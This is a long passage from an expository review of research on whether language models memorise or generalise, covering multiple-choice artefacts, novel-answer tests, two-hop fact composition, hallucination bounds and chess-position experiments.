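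The models followed the false sentence less often if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. On the best-known third of the facts, both did so about 71% of the time. Du and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an older open model, whose answers about familiar people and places changed less when the prompt contained new information. The effect was even larger when Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge. Claude and GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence less than 8% of the time.

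Other tests give less uniform results. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from a passage alone. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its memory with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with its memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen3 and Ministral 3, with prompts such as one stating that the capital of Poland is London. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time, and larger models still tended to do so more often. But rewording the question could change this share by as much as 95 points for the same model, so a ratio measured with one wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

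The memorisation ratio also doesn't capture help from memory other than recall of the old answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced all the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 95.7% of the questions right with the original texts and 92.3% with the invented ones. When the nine models got a reasoning question about an invented text wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar material evidently made the questions easier, but the models seldom just repeated a stored answer.

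### When the answer is printed

In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is one of the options. Even when that answer is novel, the system only has to choose it, usually from four options instead of thousands of training answers. With four options, a system that guesses at random gets 25% right on average, and one that can rule out two wrong options gets 50%.

A model can sometimes identify the correct answer from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On items it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam where guessing gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. A language model wrote many of the wrong options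 in MMLU-Pro, which may have made them easier to spot.

These scores show that the options contain clues, but other models may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model might also succeed without the question because it has memorised the test items. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a check for this, using prompts whose four options were all identical or blank, so that only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct answer could do well. The results showed that memorisation could not explain how models answered from the options alone.

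### Removing the correct option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had memorised the original answer could no longer choose it. They used questions from MMLU and a university entrance exam that had never been public. The table gives accuracy on the English versions for five of the models.

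| Model | MMLU: original → replaced | Private exam: original → replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 92% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 60% → 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 85% → 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 87% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 9% | 72% → 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, with individual losses from 10% to 93%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on memorisation. But the models lost almost as much on the private exam, which they are unlikely to have memorised, so most of the loss must have another cause. The new task is harder, because a model has to rule out every other option, whereas before it only had to pick the one that looked best. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 9% is also far below the guessing rate, probably because models have learned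 that "none of the others" is rarely the correct option, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest.

Another approach changes the question but keeps the options. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, first looked for MMLU questions that three 7-billion-parameter models had memorised. They counted a question as memorised if the model could reproduce its options word for word from the question. By this test, each model had memorised between 909 and 982 of the 14,006 questions. Surprisingly, accuracy was 47.2% lower on these questions than on the rest.

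Xu and colleagues argue that the memorised questions were not harder, since few of them are in MMLU-Pro. But their test may wrongly classify some questions as memorised, because a model can predict some sets of options, such as evenly spaced numbers, without having seen them.

Xu and colleagues then had a language model reduce each question to its subject, the property asked about and any necessary background. This removes the original wording but leaves the correct answer among the options. They scored each question for how well the tested model had memorised it and how well the model could answer the reduced version, then placed the questions on a five-by-five grid. They classed questions in the four cells with the highest memorisation and lowest ability as learned by rote. They report this share as 19.6% in one place and 20.5% in another. If the questions were spread evenly, four of the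 25 cells would hold 16% of them, so the excess is only about four percentage points. This is much weaker evidence of rote learning than the reported share suggests.

### Removing or pooling the options

Researchers can also remove the options and ask the model to write an answer. Exact matching would reject many correct answers, so Chandak and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. On difficult problems from MATH, a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers (0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed much less well with that check (0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the tested model had picked the correct option but could not write the correct answer.

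The difference persists in recent commercial systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares the two formats on 850 items from a single day in April 2026. The chatbots got 86.9% right in multiple choice but about 70% to 71% when they had to write the answer. Their ranking stayed the same, whereas Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options from other tests changed the ranking of several models.

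Some questions, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, make no sense without answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which compares the same questions with and without options, could use only 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro.

An alternative is to pool the options of several questions into one longer list. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that this reduced every model's accuracy on every benchmark tested. On QuALITY, a reading test, the best model answered every question correctly in 79% of question groups when each question kept its own options, and in 68% when the options were pooled. Larger groups have lower scores mostly because the model must answer more questions correctly. When the group size rose from three questions to six, Qwen3-32B's share of fully correct groups fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question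 fell only from 70% to 64%. If its errors were independent, those accuracies would give about 34% (0.70³) and 7% (0.64⁶).

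## Producing factual answers that training questions did not supply

Suppose a test asks where the wife of a little-known novelist was born, without offering answer options. No training question has her birthplace as its answer. A system can still answer correctly in four ways. It can copy the town from a retrieved document. It can recall the town if a text in the pretraining corpus stated where she was born. It can combine two facts if one text named the novelist's wife and another gave her birthplace. Or it can guess, perhaps by choosing the town where the novelist lived.

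A closed-book system has no document to copy from, but it can recall an answer, combine facts from training, or guess. The answer alone doesn't show which it did, so researchers have to control the questions or the training data to find out.

### Recalling a fact from a document

Pretraining text consists mostly of ordinary documents, so a closed-book system often has to answer questions about facts that it never saw in question form. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with invented events, which a model cannot have learned about elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an outline of each event, documents about it in five styles (such as news articles and blog posts), and questions with answers. The multiple-choice tests include only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

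Kirchenbauer and colleagues continued the training of several pretrained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models got better at answering the questions, although they had trained on the documents and not on the questions. Accuracy improved least with the outlines, which list the facts briefly, and more with the more varied documents. But the researchers warn that the models may have picked up the general character of the invented texts as well as individual facts. A model that has learned what sort of names and events to expect could rule out some wrong options without remembering the right one.

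In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found a more severe limit in very small models. They trained the models on 100 invented pairs of symbols, embedding each pair in some of ten types of surrounding sequence. The models eventually recalled every pair in the surroundings where they had seen it. But when a pair had appeared in very few types, the models sometimes could not recall it in a new one, and in some set-ups no amount of further training helped. Real language models are far larger and learn from more varied text, but they can still fail to recall a fact from their training data when a question presents it differently.

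### New combinations and new names

Open-book systems also get many new questions wrong, even though copying an answer from a document sounds easier than recalling it. To find out what makes these questions hard, Liu, Lewis and colleagues sorted test questions by whether their parts had appeared in training questions (*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, 2021).

They used programs to break each question into a question word, a verb, named entities with a Wikipedia page, and any other details. For example, "Who is the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*?" has the parts "who", "is", "main character" and "Green Eggs and Ham". If *S*(*q*) is the set of parts in a question *q*, the three categories are:

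- **Overlap:** *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*q′*) for some training question *q′*. One training question contains all the parts.
- **New combination:** *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*q′*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*q′*ₖ), but *S*(*q*) ⊄ *S*(*q′*ᵢ) for every *i*. The training questions contain all the parts between them, but no single one contains them all.
- **New entity:** *S*(*q*) contains a named entity that is in no training question.

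A training set might contain only two questions, "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "When did Jane Austen finish *Persuasion*?" The test question "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" would then be a new combination, because "who", "wrote" and "*Persuasion*" all occur in training but not in the same question. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" would contain a new entity, *Middlemarch*.

Comparing questions by their sets of parts ignores the order of those parts. For example, "Which team beat Chelsea?" and "Which team did Chelsea beat?" have essentially the same parts but different answers. Four expert annotators therefore checked the programs' classifications and accepted a question as overlap only if it paraphrased a training question. In Open Natural Questions, this left 837 overlap questions, 1,105 new combinations and 597 questions with new entities. The other 30% of the test set did not fit any category cleanly, often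 because a detail in the question had no exact match in training.

The table gives exact-match scores on Open Natural Questions. The version of FiD here scored 53.1 overall, slightly higher than the version Lewis and colleagues tested.

| System | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD (open-book) | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RePAQ (searches 65 million generated questions) | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
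| RAG (open-book) | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR (open-book) | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART (closed-book) | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The two closed-book systems did worst on new entities, as one would expect, since they must already know something about each name. The other four did worst on new combinations. Liu and colleagues conclude that systems with access to outside text handle unfamiliar names comparatively well but struggle to generalise to new combinations.

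FiD's gap of 7.7 points, plus or minus about 4.9, is probably real, but RePAQ's gap of 2.6 points could be chance. The other datasets only partly support the conclusion. On TriviaQA, FiD scored 8 points lower on new combinations than on new entities and DPR 13 points lower, but RAG's two scores were almost equal and RePAQ did better on new combinations. On WebQuestions, RAG and DPR scored about the same on both categories. Liu and colleagues point out that the training set of WebQuestions is so small that even well-known names count as new.

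### Why new combinations were harder

Retrieval does not explain the gap on Open Natural Questions. DPR's retriever, which FiD also uses, found a passage containing the answer about equally often for both categories:

| Passages retrieved | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 20 | 89.5% | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Top 100 | 92.0% | 82.4% | 83.1% |

FiD receives 100 passages. If it was right only when at least one of them contained the answer, then, given such a passage, it correctly answered about 86% of overlap questions, 57% of questions with new entities and 49% of questions with new combinations. Most of the difference in accuracy between these question types therefore arises after retrieval.

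Liu and colleagues suggest that searches involving common names return more misleading passages. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered "2.2 million", which one passage gave as the number of farms. Another passage from the same Wikipedia article gave the correct answer, 3.2 million. New combinations contain only names that already occur in training questions, so they are more likely to involve a country or another common topic. Among new combinations, FiD was less accurate when the name was more common.

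Another of their experiments counts against this explanation. They replaced 99% of FiD's passages with random ones and left one that contained the answer. FiD's score rose to 46.1 on new combinations and to 54.0 on new entities, but the gap between them stayed at about 8 points. Misleading passages had evidently lowered both scores by similar amounts.

A better explanation may be that the retrieved passages covered only part of the question. FiD was asked, for example, who played Mary in *Christmas with the Kranks*. No retrieved passage mentioned both Mary and the film, so the passages did not show which of the film's actresses played her. FiD answered Julie Gonzalo, but the correct answer was Felicity Huffman. In the few examples that Liu and colleagues checked, passages for questions with new entities more often covered both names. With so few examples, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

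To test directly whether unfamiliar names cause errors, they took 100 questions that each contained one new entity and replaced that entity, in both the question and the passages, with a name from the training set. FiD gave the same answer to 73 of the questions. Some of the other 27 answers changed because the program had marked the wrong words as the name, or because FiD gave a date at a different level of detail. Only three wrong answers became right. Apparently, FiD needs to match a name in the question to the same name in a passage, and the name's familiarity makes little difference to this.

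When every passage was random, FiD correctly answered only 3.6% of all questions and only 5.1% of the overlap questions, even though it had trained on paraphrases of the latter. Its high score on the overlap questions therefore can't come simply from recalling stored answers. Training on a similar question may instead have taught it which answer to pick out when a passage contains it.

### New questions often have old answers

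These categories describe the question, so a question with a new combination or a new entity can still have an answer that appeared in the training questions. For example, "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" can be a new combination, but it has a seen answer if a training question has the answer Jane Austen. The scores in the table are therefore not scores on novel answers, and for a closed-book system the difference between the two sets of scores is large.

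BART correctly answered about 5.0% of the 1,702 questions in the new-combination and new-entity groups combined. For all questions without a paraphrase in training, the figure calculated from Lewis and colleagues' reported scores is almost the same, at 5.1%. By their figures, more than nine in ten of those correct answers were seen answers. BART's 5.9% on new combinations therefore comes mostly from choosing well among familiar answers, and is little evidence that BART can produce new ones.

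T5-11B also often gave answers that appeared in the training data, in 63.2% of its responses to new combinations and 53.3% of its responses to new entities. Some of this is appropriate, since about 46% of the questions without a paraphrase have answers that appear in the training data. Sorting questions by both their parts and their answers would separate their effects, but some of the resulting groups would be small.

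### Combining two facts

A model can answer "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" from a single sentence in its training text, even if the question's wording is new. A stricter test asks for an answer that follows from two facts the training text never put together. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

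Models often fail on such questions even when they can answer each half separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a model may correctly identify the bridge entity internally, but its later layers often do not use it.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because a model could connect Yoko Ono with "Imagine" from the many texts that mention both, without going through Lennon. Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities, here the song and the wife, occur together in training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites their research as finding that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' performance on two-hop questions. It adds that a whole pretraining corpus is very hard to filter.

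Excluding such pairs doesn't rule out guessing. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could answer "the United States" because she is American, without using her birth year, 1984.

Balesni and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the facts. They made up 693 trios of two people and a city, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, in the following way:

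1. For all 693 trios, the training data included questions about each fact separately, in 30 different wordings.
2. For 450 trios, it also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both directly and with the intermediate step written out.
3. The two-hop questions about the other 243 trios served as the test.

The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly and usually answered the test questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though they had seen worked examples for 450 trios.

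One possible reason is the order in which a model looks things up. These models are transformers, a type of network that processes input through a series of layers. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, and the model should be able to answer those if order were the only problem. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to learn the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but the direct answers did not improve.

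The models succeeded when both invented facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The failure therefore concerns two facts that a model learned separately through fine-tuning, and is weaker evidence about facts from pretraining.

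*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026) supports this reading. It reports that fine-tuning stores a new fact in a form suited to stating it but not to using it in further steps. A model taught that someone has changed citizenship can name the new country but not that person's head of state. When the researchers inserted the model's own internal representation of the new country into its middle layers, the model could largely complete the second step. Their training method, LEGIBLE, made models combine newly learned facts more often than facts they already knew, and it also worked on the test by Balesni and colleagues. The usual way of teaching invented facts was therefore partly responsible for the models' failure on them.

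Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models from scratch on an artificial corpus and tested them on two-hop questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. A looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers more than once, did no better. Zhang and Chen then designed three versions of the looped model that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of them answered the questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

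### Two-step questions about real facts

Large commercial models have improved at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to link his age at death to radon. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

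| Model, answering without written reasoning | Two facts | Three facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more text to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and Claude 17% on two facts. All the models scored at or near chance on four facts.

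Gemini's score is less certain than the others because the model's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if Gemini returned any reasoning with it, but acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. The improvement since GPT-4 is still large, and Claude's score does not have this problem.

The answer to each of these questions is a familiar name, such as an element or a US state, but the model has to make a new connection between known things to produce it. A test of novel answers, as Lewis and colleagues define them, would not detect this, because "radon" could easily be a training answer.

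### Facts that nothing else implies

Other facts cannot be inferred. If no training text states a person's birthday, a model cannot work it out from other people's birthdays. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. They contrast them with systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, that a model can work out from a rule.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They then derived a lower limit on how often a base model, one that has only been pretrained, makes such errors. The limit depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only one to answer a particular question. This rate is the Good-Turing estimate applied to questions instead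 of answers.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 times, eight times for each of ten famous people and once for each of 20 other people. The singleton rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. The model has seen all 30 birthdays and may be able to recall every one. But by the Good-Turing estimate, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next question is about someone who is not in the training text. If the model gives a date for that person, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

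The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It covers all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*, and is the difference between how often the model produces one of them and how often one occurs in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could predict its training text better by rescaling the probabilities of those responses.

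They also prove that some perfectly calibrated model makes hardly more errors than the singleton rate. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and *δ* = 0, the two results give:

| Training examples | Any model's error rate is at least | The best calibrated model's error rate is at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | no guarantee | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

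Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. The table shows that this is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if these assumptions fail. More importantly here, the proof also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so nothing the model has learned can help with an unseen question. The bound therefore does not apply to the answers Yoko Ono and radon, which a model can infer from other facts.

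Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a similar result without assuming calibration. They show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, also produce false ones. More training data alone cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. They too assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which rules out inferring which ones are true.

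*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which errors were related to single-mention facts and calibration, as the theory predicts, but the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type and size of model and with the data. The singleton rate is therefore a poor predictor of a particular model's score.

The theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can indicate which subjects models are likely to hallucinate about. Its example is what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which might appear in one post and nowhere else. The titles of research articles, however, usually recur in reference lists, indexes and their authors' web pages, so the theory gives no reason why models must invent titles, although they often have.

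### What a closed-book test can fairly ask

A model can avoid errors about unknown birthdays by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that later training can teach a model to abstain. But exact match scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong date, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

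One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −0.99.

A closed-book test question is fair if the pretraining corpus states the fact several times in different words, even if no training question has that answer. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, an answer that Lewis and colleagues count as novel, easily meets this condition. A fact that the corpus states only once is harder for a model to produce, although a single copy did help the models Wei and colleagues trained.

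The test can also ask for a combination of known facts. To interpret a failure, researchers need to check that the model can answer each step separately and can answer the whole question when allowed to write out the steps. Balesni and colleagues tested models that passed both checks but still failed when they had to answer directly. Direct answers alone would have made it look as if the models lacked the facts.

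A model can't fairly be expected to know an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training corpus, and its best response to a question about one is to abstain. Many real facts, however, are partly predictable. A person's name and language make some birthplaces much more likely than others, so a correct answer may combine partial knowledge with luck. Greenblatt's precaution of calculating the score from always giving the most common answer helps show how much luck could contribute.

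## Answers that must be worked out

Comparing answer strings is a poor way to judge whether a question is new to a system that can derive the answer. A person who can add can work out a total they have never seen, but not a stranger's birthday.

Suppose the task in a puzzle is to count the ways of seating nine guests that satisfy a dozen conditions, and the answer is 2. The number 2 occurs in every sizeable training set, so the puzzle has a seen answer even if nobody has written a similar puzzle before.

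The scheme can be useless for a dataset with few possible answers. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 100, all equally common, the chance that a particular answer is missing from 1,000 training questions is about one in 21,000, so the novel-answer subset will be almost empty. The same happens with yes-or-no questions, however hard they are.

String matching can also overstate how much generalisation a question requires. The product of 48,317 and 2,906 is 140,409,202, which is probably not the answer to any question in a training set. The answer therefore counts as novel, but finding it only requires long multiplication, which the system may have practised thousands of times.

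For these questions, the problem or the method has to be new. A problem is new if the reference set does not contain it in any wording. A method is new if it solves no problem in the reference set, which also rules out semantic duplicates. The multiplication is a new problem that needs a familiar method.

A program can list all the answers in a training set but not all the methods, so researchers need a workable approximation. In *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, Hartill (2024) calls a question compositional if a model probably cannot answer it by recalling the answer to a similar training example or by retrieving any single document. This definition depends on how similar two questions are and does not specify whether their answers match.

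### Two models, one set of test items

Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues (2023) describe one of that thesis's experiments in a separate paper, *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* They tested BART, but most of their questions came with a passage or a list of options, so the model did not have to supply the facts from memory.

They first had to find test items that BART could not have memorised from its question-answering data. For every pair of a test item and a training item, they calculated a score:

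similarity = 100 × (question similarity + answer similarity) ÷ 2

The question part includes any passage or options. Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. These are some of the pairs they found:

| Test question (answer) | Training question (answer) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
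| What is a tool for indicating air pressure? (barometer) | Which weather instrument measures air pressure? (barometer) | 95.1 |
| Which team went scoreless in the third quarter? (Vikings) | Who had the lowest number of field goal yards in total? (Vikings) | 90.0 |
| Will Seattle have more or less sulfur oxides in the air than St. Louis? (less) | Were sulfonamides more or less toxic than arsphenamine? (less) | 81.1 |
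| What must be done to classify minerals? (scratch them) | What is argmin(duco 14490.16 silvanus 16272 scratchification 3156.6)? (scratchification) | 59.9 |

In the first pair, one item paraphrases the other. The second and third pairs each contain different questions, but a model could still get the test item right for a bad reason, such as having learned to answer "Vikings" when a passage is about field goals. In the last pair, the training item asks for the word with the smallest number after it, and its resemblance to the test item is a coincidence of spelling.

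Hartill and colleagues set the threshold at 60. They tried different thresholds, reading the ten most similar pairs in each test, until they found one at which no pair looked memorisable and enough items remained. The lowest-scoring pair they judged memorisable was well above 60.

The threshold alone can miss a test item that has the same answer as a training item, because the pair scores below 60 whenever the similarity of their questions is below 0.20. Hartill and colleagues therefore also removed any test item whose answer shared a word with the answer to its most similar training item. They call the remaining items "unmemorisable". This second filter compares each test item with only one training item, because comparing it with all of them would have removed too many test items. Some unmemorisable items may still have seen answers in Lewis and colleagues' sense.

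DROP is a reading test that requires simple numerical reasoning, and many of its answers are small numbers such as 1, 2 or 5. These recur so often that the filters were much more likely to remove questions with numeric answers. Hartill and colleagues avoided this bias by removing all such questions from DROP and from DROP-CS, a set of slightly altered DROP items. Their results therefore cover questions such as which player threw the shortest pass, but not questions that ask for a sum or a count.

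Hartill and colleagues kept the test items the same and changed the training, because comparing the unmemorisable items with the rest of a test would confuse the effects of memorisation with those of difficulty. They fine-tuned one version of BART on a collection of question-answering datasets, and another on the same collection plus two artificial datasets that give practice in simple numerical reasoning. One of these contains short passages about topics such as field goals, and the other contains symbolic expressions like the one in the table. Neither model was trained on any of the seven tests.

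Both versions started from the same pretrained BART, so both had access to anything it had memorised in pretraining. If the second version did better on items that neither could have memorised from the fine-tuning data, memorisation would not explain the improvement. The table gives averages over three training runs. The first four tests use F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the accepted one, and the other three use the percentage of correct choices.

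| Test | Unmemorisable items | All items: without → with numerical training | Unmemorisable items: without → with numerical training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 652 of 3,277 | 40.2 → 46.5 | 41.7 → 45.5 |
| DROP-CS | 110 of 478 | 32.0 → 38.2 | 38.5 → 42.2 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a described situation) | 197 of 1,688 | 41.2 → 51.9 | 41.9 → 52.6 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 759 of 4,341 | 57.3 → 56.6 | 53.4 → 51.4 |
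| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 588 of 1,838 | 63.5 → 62.3 | 60.3 → 60.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 129 of 1,221 | 55.6 → 55.4 | 60.7 → 61.0 |
| QASC (science) | 99 of 926 | 37.7 → 36.2 | 36.4 → 33.7 |

On the unmemorisable items, the extra training raised the score by 3.8 points on DROP (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0) and 10.7 points on ROPES (4.8 to 16.7), which are relative gains of 9.0% and 25.7%. The DROP interval only just excludes zero. None of the other five changes was statistically significant. DROP-CS improved by about as much as DROP, but it has only 110 unmemorisable items.

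Hartill and colleagues conclude that the extra training taught BART some numerical reasoning, though they acknowledge that the experiment cannot identify the mechanism. Part of the gain on DROP could come from familiarity with sports reports, because one of the artificial datasets uses vocabulary similar to DROP's. Such familiarity doesn't explain the gain on ROPES, whose passages cover subjects like power stations and data storage. But many ROPES questions have only two possible answers, such as "more" or "less", or 6 PM or 7 PM. Practice at picking the item with the largest or smallest number might help with those without teaching much else. Even if BART learned only this modest skill, it carried over to a test that the extra training wasn't designed for, so it is more than the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

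In the founding study, BART had no passage to read and scored 0.8% on novel answers. On DROP, where the passage supplies the facts, even the version of BART without numerical training scored 41.7 on unmemorisable items, slightly more than its 40.2 on the whole test. The two results are on different scales, and picking a name out of a passage is much easier than producing one from memory. But they show that BART could answer some new questions when the passage contained the necessary information, and that its failure on novel factual answers was largely due to a lack of knowledge.

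### Chess positions from well known to random

Hartill and colleagues could search their fine-tuning data because they had chosen it. Outsiders cannot search the training data of commercial models, so *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses chess, for which game records are public. If a position has occurred in thousands of published games, it was probably in a model's training data. There are also about 10⁴³ possible positions, so it is easy to create one that was not in any model's training data.

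Chess moves are another case in which answer matching is useless. "Nf3", which moves a knight to the square f3, is a good move in countless recorded games, so the novelty has to be in the position. The rules, meanwhile, are the same everywhere. Pleiss and colleagues created 500 positions of each of three types:

- **Well-known positions** come from standard openings. Each occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players.
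- **Random-move positions** result from ten random legal moves by each side. None of them is in the database, but they still look much like the early part of a game.
- **Scattered positions** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most could never arise between competent players.

Pleiss and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models received each position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The newer models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 also ran at a moderate one.

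To score a move, the chess program Stockfish evaluated the position before and after it. The difference is the centipawn loss, in hundredths of a pawn:

loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

A move with a loss under 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one with a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as losing the game. Each cell gives the results for well-known, random-move and scattered positions, in that order.

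| Model | Illegal moves | Average centipawn loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% → 82.4% → 95.8% | 648 → 893 → 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% → 28.0% → 67.6% | 175 → 514 → 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% → 21.0% → 65.0% | 56 → 441 → 838 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% → 8.2% → 51.6% | 14 → 207 → 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2% → 17.0% → 72.0% | 35 → 434 → 830 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% → 0.0% → 12.4% | 9 → 70 → 287 |

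The models gave every move in two notations. The GPT figures here use one notation and the Gemini and Claude figures use the other, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Newer GPT models improved mainly on positions that were probably in their training data. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by about 70% on well-known positions but by only 6% on scattered ones. Even when GPT models without substantial reasoning made legal moves on scattered positions, those moves were no better than random legal moves.

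Good moves may be harder to find in strange positions, and Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so they put more weight on the illegal moves. Checking whether a move is legal follows the same procedure in any position, so a player who knows the rules might need more time in a strange position but should still get it right. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on the king. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces.

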